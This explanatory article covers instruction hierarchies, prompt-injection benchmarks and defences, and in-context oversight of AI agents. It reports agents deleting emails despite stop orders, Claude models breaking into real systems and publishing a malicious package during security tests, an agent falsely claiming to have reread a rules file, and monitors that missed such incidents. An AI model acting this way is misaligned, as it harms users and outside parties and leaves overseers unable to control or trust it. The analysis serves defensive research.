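B_0 contains every possible reply, and C_i contains the replies that satisfy the instructions from role i. Suppose the cooking site's operator tells the model to recommend only pans the site sells, and a visitor asks for one under £30. An acceptable reply recommends a pan from the site that costs less than £30. If a web page then contains an instruction to recommend a rival's pan, no reply can satisfy all three, so the model ignores the page's instruction.

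This rule would let a web page make the model end its summary of a pancake recipe with "pineapple", because doing so breaks no higher instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this problem by giving tool results no authority by default.

*IH-Challenge* uses reinforcement learning to train a model against a second model that keeps adapting its attacks. Each exercise contains a simple rule from a trusted role, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a space for a conflicting message. The second model fills the space with a message, tests whether it makes the first model break the rule, and revises it within a limited number of tries. The first model then trains on the result, and a short program scores its replies.

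The table shows how this changed GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance to attacks, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests handled properly, IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled properly, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
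| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The model did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, though its ordinary chat answers got slightly worse. Some exercises were designed to prevent such refusals by including harmless requests that looked forbidden and counting refusals as failures. Without these exercises, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, but the share of harmless requests handled properly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

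The internal test used attacks fixed in advance, so the perfect score on it is less impressive than it looks. People who could revise their attacks still broke the trained model's rules in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before training. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 before training.

Training of this kind could also teach a model to trust early text instead of the role, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that runs two conflicting text-processing instructions as programs and trains the model to prefer the output of the higher-ranked one.

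### What models let through

On average, the models in IH-Benchmark followed the system's rule in 84.6% of conflicts with users, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with tool results. Scores varied much more for tool results, with a low of 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B.

The results also depended on what the injected instruction asked for.

| What the injection tried to change | Cases in which models resisted |
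|---|---|
| Format, wording or language of the reply | 49.8% |
| The user's goal or required steps | 66.6% |
| Accuracy or completeness of the information | 66.7% |
| Details of a tool call, such as its target | 76.7% |
| Which actions the agent took | 77.7% |
| What information it disclosed | 80.3% |

Harmless-looking additions like "pineapple" succeeded most often. Models resisted attempts to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but attempts to change the language of the reply only 45.9% of the time. They may have learned to recognise dangerous actions better than they learned to ignore instructions from tools in general. Developers could therefore overestimate the risk of theft if they test only with harmless instructions, or miss altered facts in a summary if they test only for theft.

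Agents can also receive instructions from sources that don't fit neatly into four roles, such as several members of a group chat. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tests this with 853 tasks, in which tags assign each instruction one of up to 12 priority levels. In the April 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

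These scores understate how often models followed each instruction, because a model had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass. The coding tasks had six winning style rules on average, so a model that followed each rule 92% of the time would pass about 61% of them. GPT-5.4 passed roughly that share with high reasoning effort and 15.5% with no reasoning.

Accuracy was 7 to 24 points lower on the version with 12 levels than on the version with 6. The 12-level version also had more instructions and more conflicts, so the number of levels may not be the only cause. None of the instructions were disguised as attacks, and all the conflicts were within a single message. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can apply a complicated ranking, which it would need to do even if nobody were trying to deceive it.

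### Four kinds of defence

The simplest defence is to repeat the user's task after the untrusted text. The assistant would read the pancake page and then the visitor's request for a summary a second time. This puts the request after the injected line, so the defence relies on the same recency effect that might help the attack. It should do little for a model that hardly favours late text. An agent that opens 20 pages would also need 20 reminders, since each new page becomes the latest text.

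Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranked instruction made GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. They also tried other additions, such as having a second model rewrite the answer. After the hierarchy training, these generally improved robustness only a little and caused a larger loss of ability, and some reduced both robustness and ability.

Another approach is to mark untrusted text as data. In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed that software signal the source throughout the text, not only at its boundaries. Operators can also put a warning in the system prompt. In IH-Benchmark, a short warning that tool results were untrusted raised average resistance from 63.4% to 69.3%, and a detailed one raised it to 76.2%. The warnings helped even though they came at the start of the context.

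The averages hide large differences between models. With the detailed warning, Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%. Once warned, Grok could evidently tell much of the injected text apart from the user's request. Nova either could not tell them apart or did not act on the difference. Role confusion may be one reason marking can fail, since a label has to compete with the style of the text inside it.

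Training changes how much weight the model gives each source, so this defense can work wherever the text appears and without a reminder. But attackers can keep looking for wording that the training did not cover. A separate monitor can catch some of the attacks that get past the trained model. When a second copy of the trained GPT-5 Mini checked each reply for broken rules, human attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks, down from 11.7%.

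The fourth approach is to stop untrusted text from choosing actions, as in a design that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025. On the cooking site, one model would see only the visitor's request and plan the steps: open the page, extract the recipe and summarise it. A second model, with no tools, would read the page and return the ingredients and method. An instruction injected into the page might still add "pineapple" to the summary, but however late or emphatic it was, it couldn't make the assistant send an email, because the plan contains no such step.

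This protects the choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the content is true, so a page could still list a cup of salt instead of a cup of sugar. The design is also awkward when the next step legitimately depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests. An operator can give authority to a particular tool, such as one that checks permissions, but as McCauley and colleagues point out, a claim of authority inside a document doesn't give the document any.

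### Attack rates on recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish injection results in their system cards, but they test different things. In the table, direct attacks come from the user, and the other attacks are hidden in material an agent reads.

| Model | Test | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's attack model, GPT-Red | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | 3.77% |
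| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent without safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 0.41% |

The OpenAI figures come from an August 2026 update reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol on hidden instructions, at 3.32% and 2.94%. VentureBeat reported the browser results from Anthropic's May system card, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took the coding results from the June card for Fable 5. Anthropic also says in the June card that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by the company Gray Swan. Newer models, such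 as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, may have different rates.

The two companies can't be ranked on these figures, because the attacks, tools and safeguards all differ. The two browser results show how much protection can come from outside the model. A finished product can therefore have a low attack success rate even if its model doesn't reliably ignore injected text, which matters to developers who build agents without the same safeguards.

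The number of attempts also matters. According to VentureBeat, all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the success rate over 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

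If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, the attacker would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The lower figure after 200 means some situations were much harder to attack than others. An attacker who can put text on many web pages gets many attempts, so for a browser agent the rate after repeated attempts is often more useful than the rate for a single attempt.

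## Can an agent be overseen by instructions in its context?

Suppose the cooking site lets its assistant work through the customer service inbox, where it can answer messages, delete old ones and send refunds. The operator could supervise it through text. The system prompt would contain standing rules ("Never share a customer's address") and approval requirements ("Ask before refunding more than £50"). Software would add periodic reminders, and a second model would review the agent's actions and flag the kinds listed in its own prompt. Anthropic suggests an approval rule of this kind for Claude Fable 5, under which the model should pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, or input that only the user can provide.

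Instructions in an agent's context can oversee it only if the rule is still there when the agent needs it, and the agent gives it enough weight relative to newer text and applies it as broadly or narrowly as its author intended. The agent also has to report any conflict between the rule and the rest of its context, because otherwise nobody will know to resolve it.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

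In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until told, but it started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts on X, including a screenshot in which Yue writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent keeps running commands. According to Fortune (2026), the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

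Yue blamed compaction, in which software replaces a long context with a summary. She said the real inbox was large enough to trigger it and the summary left out the instruction. If so, the rule was no longer in the agent's context, so the agent didn't give it too little weight. But the cause isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that some old instructions to "be proactive" might have remained in the agent's files. Losing the rule also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, unless the software held them until the run ended.

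*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before its context was summarised. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions: 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

Repeating the rule in the user's next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained partly because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

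In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether losing the rule causes the violations. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never broke the rule while it was still in view, but broke it in 30% of cases after their context was summarized. For GLM-5.1, one of the seven, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of cases, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to zero.

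Summarising raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. In-context oversight is therefore least reliable for company-specific rules, which depend on it most. Chen used very short summaries, which made the problem worse. The violation rate was 28% with a 15-word limit and 7% with a 300-word limit.

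Leading models also lose rules on realistic tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Across models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.9 in the first summary to 1.9 in the tenth. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule seldom returns. Some of the rise may also come from a changing mix of models, because models that summarise more often account for more of the later figures.

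The agents sometimes cheated, but they started before the first summary, so losing the rules can't have made them start. An agent that is already cheating may even be less likely to include the rules in its summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover many requirements from its files, but a user's warning not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

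Salience affects what a summary keeps. In one test by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss kept 9% of plainly worded constraints and 22% of those introduced with "This is an important constraint:". Most of the summarising models also kept a constraint more often when it came late in the conversation, closer to the instruction to summarise, but most constraints were still lost.

A safer approach is to store the rules where the software won't summarise them. In Chen's tests, summarising raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, but not at all when it was in a system message that the software preserved. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from each user message into a separate list, which the software added after the summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. The questions had two possible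 answers, so 54% was little better than guessing. The software would also need to remove withdrawn rules from such a list.

### When the context contains a false statement

A false statement that stays in the context can cause problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

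Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated.

The model could recognise evidence that the internet was real. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. So something in its context biased its judgement, either the original statement or the model's own earlier reasoning and actions.

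The timing suggests that the model's own earlier work influenced its answers. The researchers paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it decided to publish the package, but in only about 15% by action 250. If the false statement alone had outweighed the evidence, the model should have denied the possibility from the start.

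The researchers also added text to the recorded sessions and let the models continue. The table shows how often Mythos 5 kept acting outside its test environment and how often Claude Opus 4.7 kept interacting with a real company's website.

| Model | Added text | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
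| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The zero for Mythos 5 covers only its planned upload to PyPI. In 22% of those attempts, it looked for a simulated site to use instead.

Signs that the system was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it might be real (88% instead of 11%), but no less likely to continue. This points to recklessness, since the model noticed the evidence and carried on. But one explicit sentence did stop the upload, so Mythos 5 may also give too much weight to direct statements compared with evidence it has to interpret.

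The simulation explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. The company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and the model assumed the company was part of the exercise. This is closer to reading the task too broadly. An early version of Opus 4.6, which was involved in the fourth incident, never described its surroundings as simulated either.

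Mythos 5's trust in the stated premise probably contributed to two of the incidents, but it persisted with the task in all four. An experimenter could measure the premise's effect by deleting the statements about the simulation and the internet from the prompt and repeating the test. If Mythos 5 then stopped much more often, it had given those statements too much weight.

Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no single cause for them in training. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after concluding that they were in a simulation. They were right in this test, so it can't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

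None of the agents had a person to consult during the task. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise when its target became unreachable, but the command didn't work. An internal research model had attacked other companies' systems after its own target shut down. When the researchers added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns in every attempt from the point where the target disappeared.

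Operators may be wrong to assume that agents will report conflicts in their instructions. The open models that Laddha and colleagues tested seldom mentioned such conflicts. Operators may get more reports if they give agents a working way to stop and explain the problem.

### Reminders during a task

Models can follow a rule less often as a conversation gets longer, even when the rule stays in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares bans with requirements in this setting. Compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20% on a Mistral model and from 60% to 10% on a Qwen model, while compliance with the requirements stayed at 93% or more. Many oversight rules are bans, so they could be affected in the same way. But using bullet points is an unusually strong habit, so this test may exaggerate the difference.

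Approval requirements are also difficult because the agent has to notice when they apply. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models were much worse at acting on a standing rule when its trigger appeared than at recalling stated facts, and got worse with longer contexts.

Agents may follow precise rules more reliably than vague ones. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines an agent that helped people reflect. The agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when told to avoid long responses and 2.3 when told to write no more than two, though the two groups of participants also differed. It didn't comply with any of the rules about its manner, such as not being too agreeable. "Ask before refunding more than £50" should therefore be a better rule than "Be careful with refunds".

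Anthropic's investigation tested timing directly. Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without this message, but it stopped immediately in 90% of attempts when the message was the last thing in its context. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's turns came after the message, 45% with two and 40% with three.

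This is a strong recency effect, since the words and the role stayed the same. But the model also continued its attack in the later turns, so those turns may have served as examples of ignoring the reminder. Anthropic calls this momentum. To separate momentum from distance, an experimenter could put three turns of harmless work after the reminder instead. In real use, a reminder that stops the agent immediately would also prevent the later attack turns.

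Reminders can help agents complete their tasks. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model kept notes on an agent's work and decided at regular intervals whether to remind it of something, such as a forgotten requirement or a failed command. With these reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer service tasks. The second model was Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger model's judgement. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, the gains were only about 2.5 points. Selective reminders worked better than reminders at every opportunity.

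Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, ran a small Qwen model on 200 coding tasks with and without reminders that appeared only before the next action. The runs with reminders had fewer errors of all four kinds they counted, including editing code without good reason and ignoring feedback from tools. They then trained the model to act as if it had received such reminders. This training, combined with other training on coding and following instructions, cut errors from 446 to 222 without any reminders during the task.

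These studies measured task success and coding errors, not whether agents asked for approval when they should. *Decision Context* (2026) warns that reminders can also do harm, since inserting a rule in a case it doesn't fit can spoil an answer that needed no change. If the cooking site's software adds the refund rule before every email, the assistant might start asking permission to send a £5 voucher.

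The role of the message containing a reminder also affects how often an agent follows it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software inserts short reminders just before decisions the agent often gets wrong, such as declaring a task finished. In early experiments, the agent followed these reminders noticeably more often when they came as user messages than as system messages. However, the gpt-oss models in the WhoWins tests responded better to late instructions in an operator's role, so operators should test both.

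Warning a model after it breaks a constraint may not stop it from breaking that constraint again. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a monitor checked constraints after each turn and sent the model a warning naming any it had clearly broken. When the monitor had flagged a constraint on one check, it flagged it on the next 53% of the time, compared with 29% when it had not. Some constraints are harder to follow than others, and there was no comparison without warnings, so this doesn't show that warnings backfire.

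An agent can also appear to follow a reminder without doing what it asks. In the forum post *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a user describes software that periodically told Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then write "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude opened the file and said it had reread it, but seven times it had loaded only 5 to 30 lines. This began after the software gave the order twice in a row, when rereading the whole file would have been pointless.

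This is one user's observation, and some commenters disputed that it showed misalignment. The instruction required a tool call and a sentence, and Claude provided both. The user has since explained the purpose and told Claude to read the whole file. The software could also insert the rules into the context automatically, so Claude wouldn't need to load them, though it would still have to follow them.

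### A second model has instructions too

A monitor that receives its rules in a prompt can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the recorded incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed this reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

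Removing the model's reasoning from what a monitor sees can make it miss an incident. In the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it was causing harm. When the monitor saw only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged nothing. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

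A monitor can also apply its own exemptions too broadly. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier checks each proposed action that no rule already allows. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that this attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

The order of the material can also affect a judge. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, found that models comparing two answers often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. Those models are old, and the test moved the answers rather than the judge's instructions. Wang and colleagues tested summarising models, which are closer to a monitor because they read a long record and follow an instruction about what to extract. These models tended to miss constraints far from that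 instruction.

The cooking site could test its monitor by giving it the same 200 records of the agent's work twice, once with the rules before each record and once with the rules after it. Half of the records should contain a violation. Suppose the monitor catches 60 violations with the rules first and 80 with the rules last, but its false alarms also rise from 5 to 25. Putting the rules last has then made the monitor flag more records overall without making it more accurate.

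### Limits that don't depend on the context

According to the prompts in the security tests, there was no internet access, but no software blocked it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A block on the connection works whether or not the model treats its environment as a simulation, and summarizing the context cannot remove it.

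Permissions work in a similar way. If Yue's agent had been able to read and label emails but not delete them, losing the instruction would have caused much less damage. If an agent needs a dangerous tool, the software can hold each request until a person approves it, so the model doesn't have to remember to ask. Approval should come through a button or another channel that the agent can't operate, because text in the context that appears to grant permission could be wrong.

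Filters outside the agent can stop some actions automatically. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, including many before the model reached the internet. But they flag so much security work that Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests. In auto mode, a blocked agent can try something else, and after three blocks in a row the software asks the user. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block. In the limited tests, it made only simple changes, and the classifier often blocked the new attempts too.

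Human approval also takes up reviewers' time. Suppose the cooking site's assistant handles 500 emails a day and 4% involve refunds over £50. If only those refunds need approval, a person has to review 20 requests a day. If every reply needs approval, the reviewer has 500 and may start approving them without reading. Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo.

Software can enforce the £50 limit exactly, but it can't easily check whether an apology to a customer is tactful or a complaint is genuine, so the operator still needs written instructions for those decisions. A cap on each payment would let the assistant send two £40 refunds for the same order, so the software should add up the refunds before checking whether the next one needs a person's approval.
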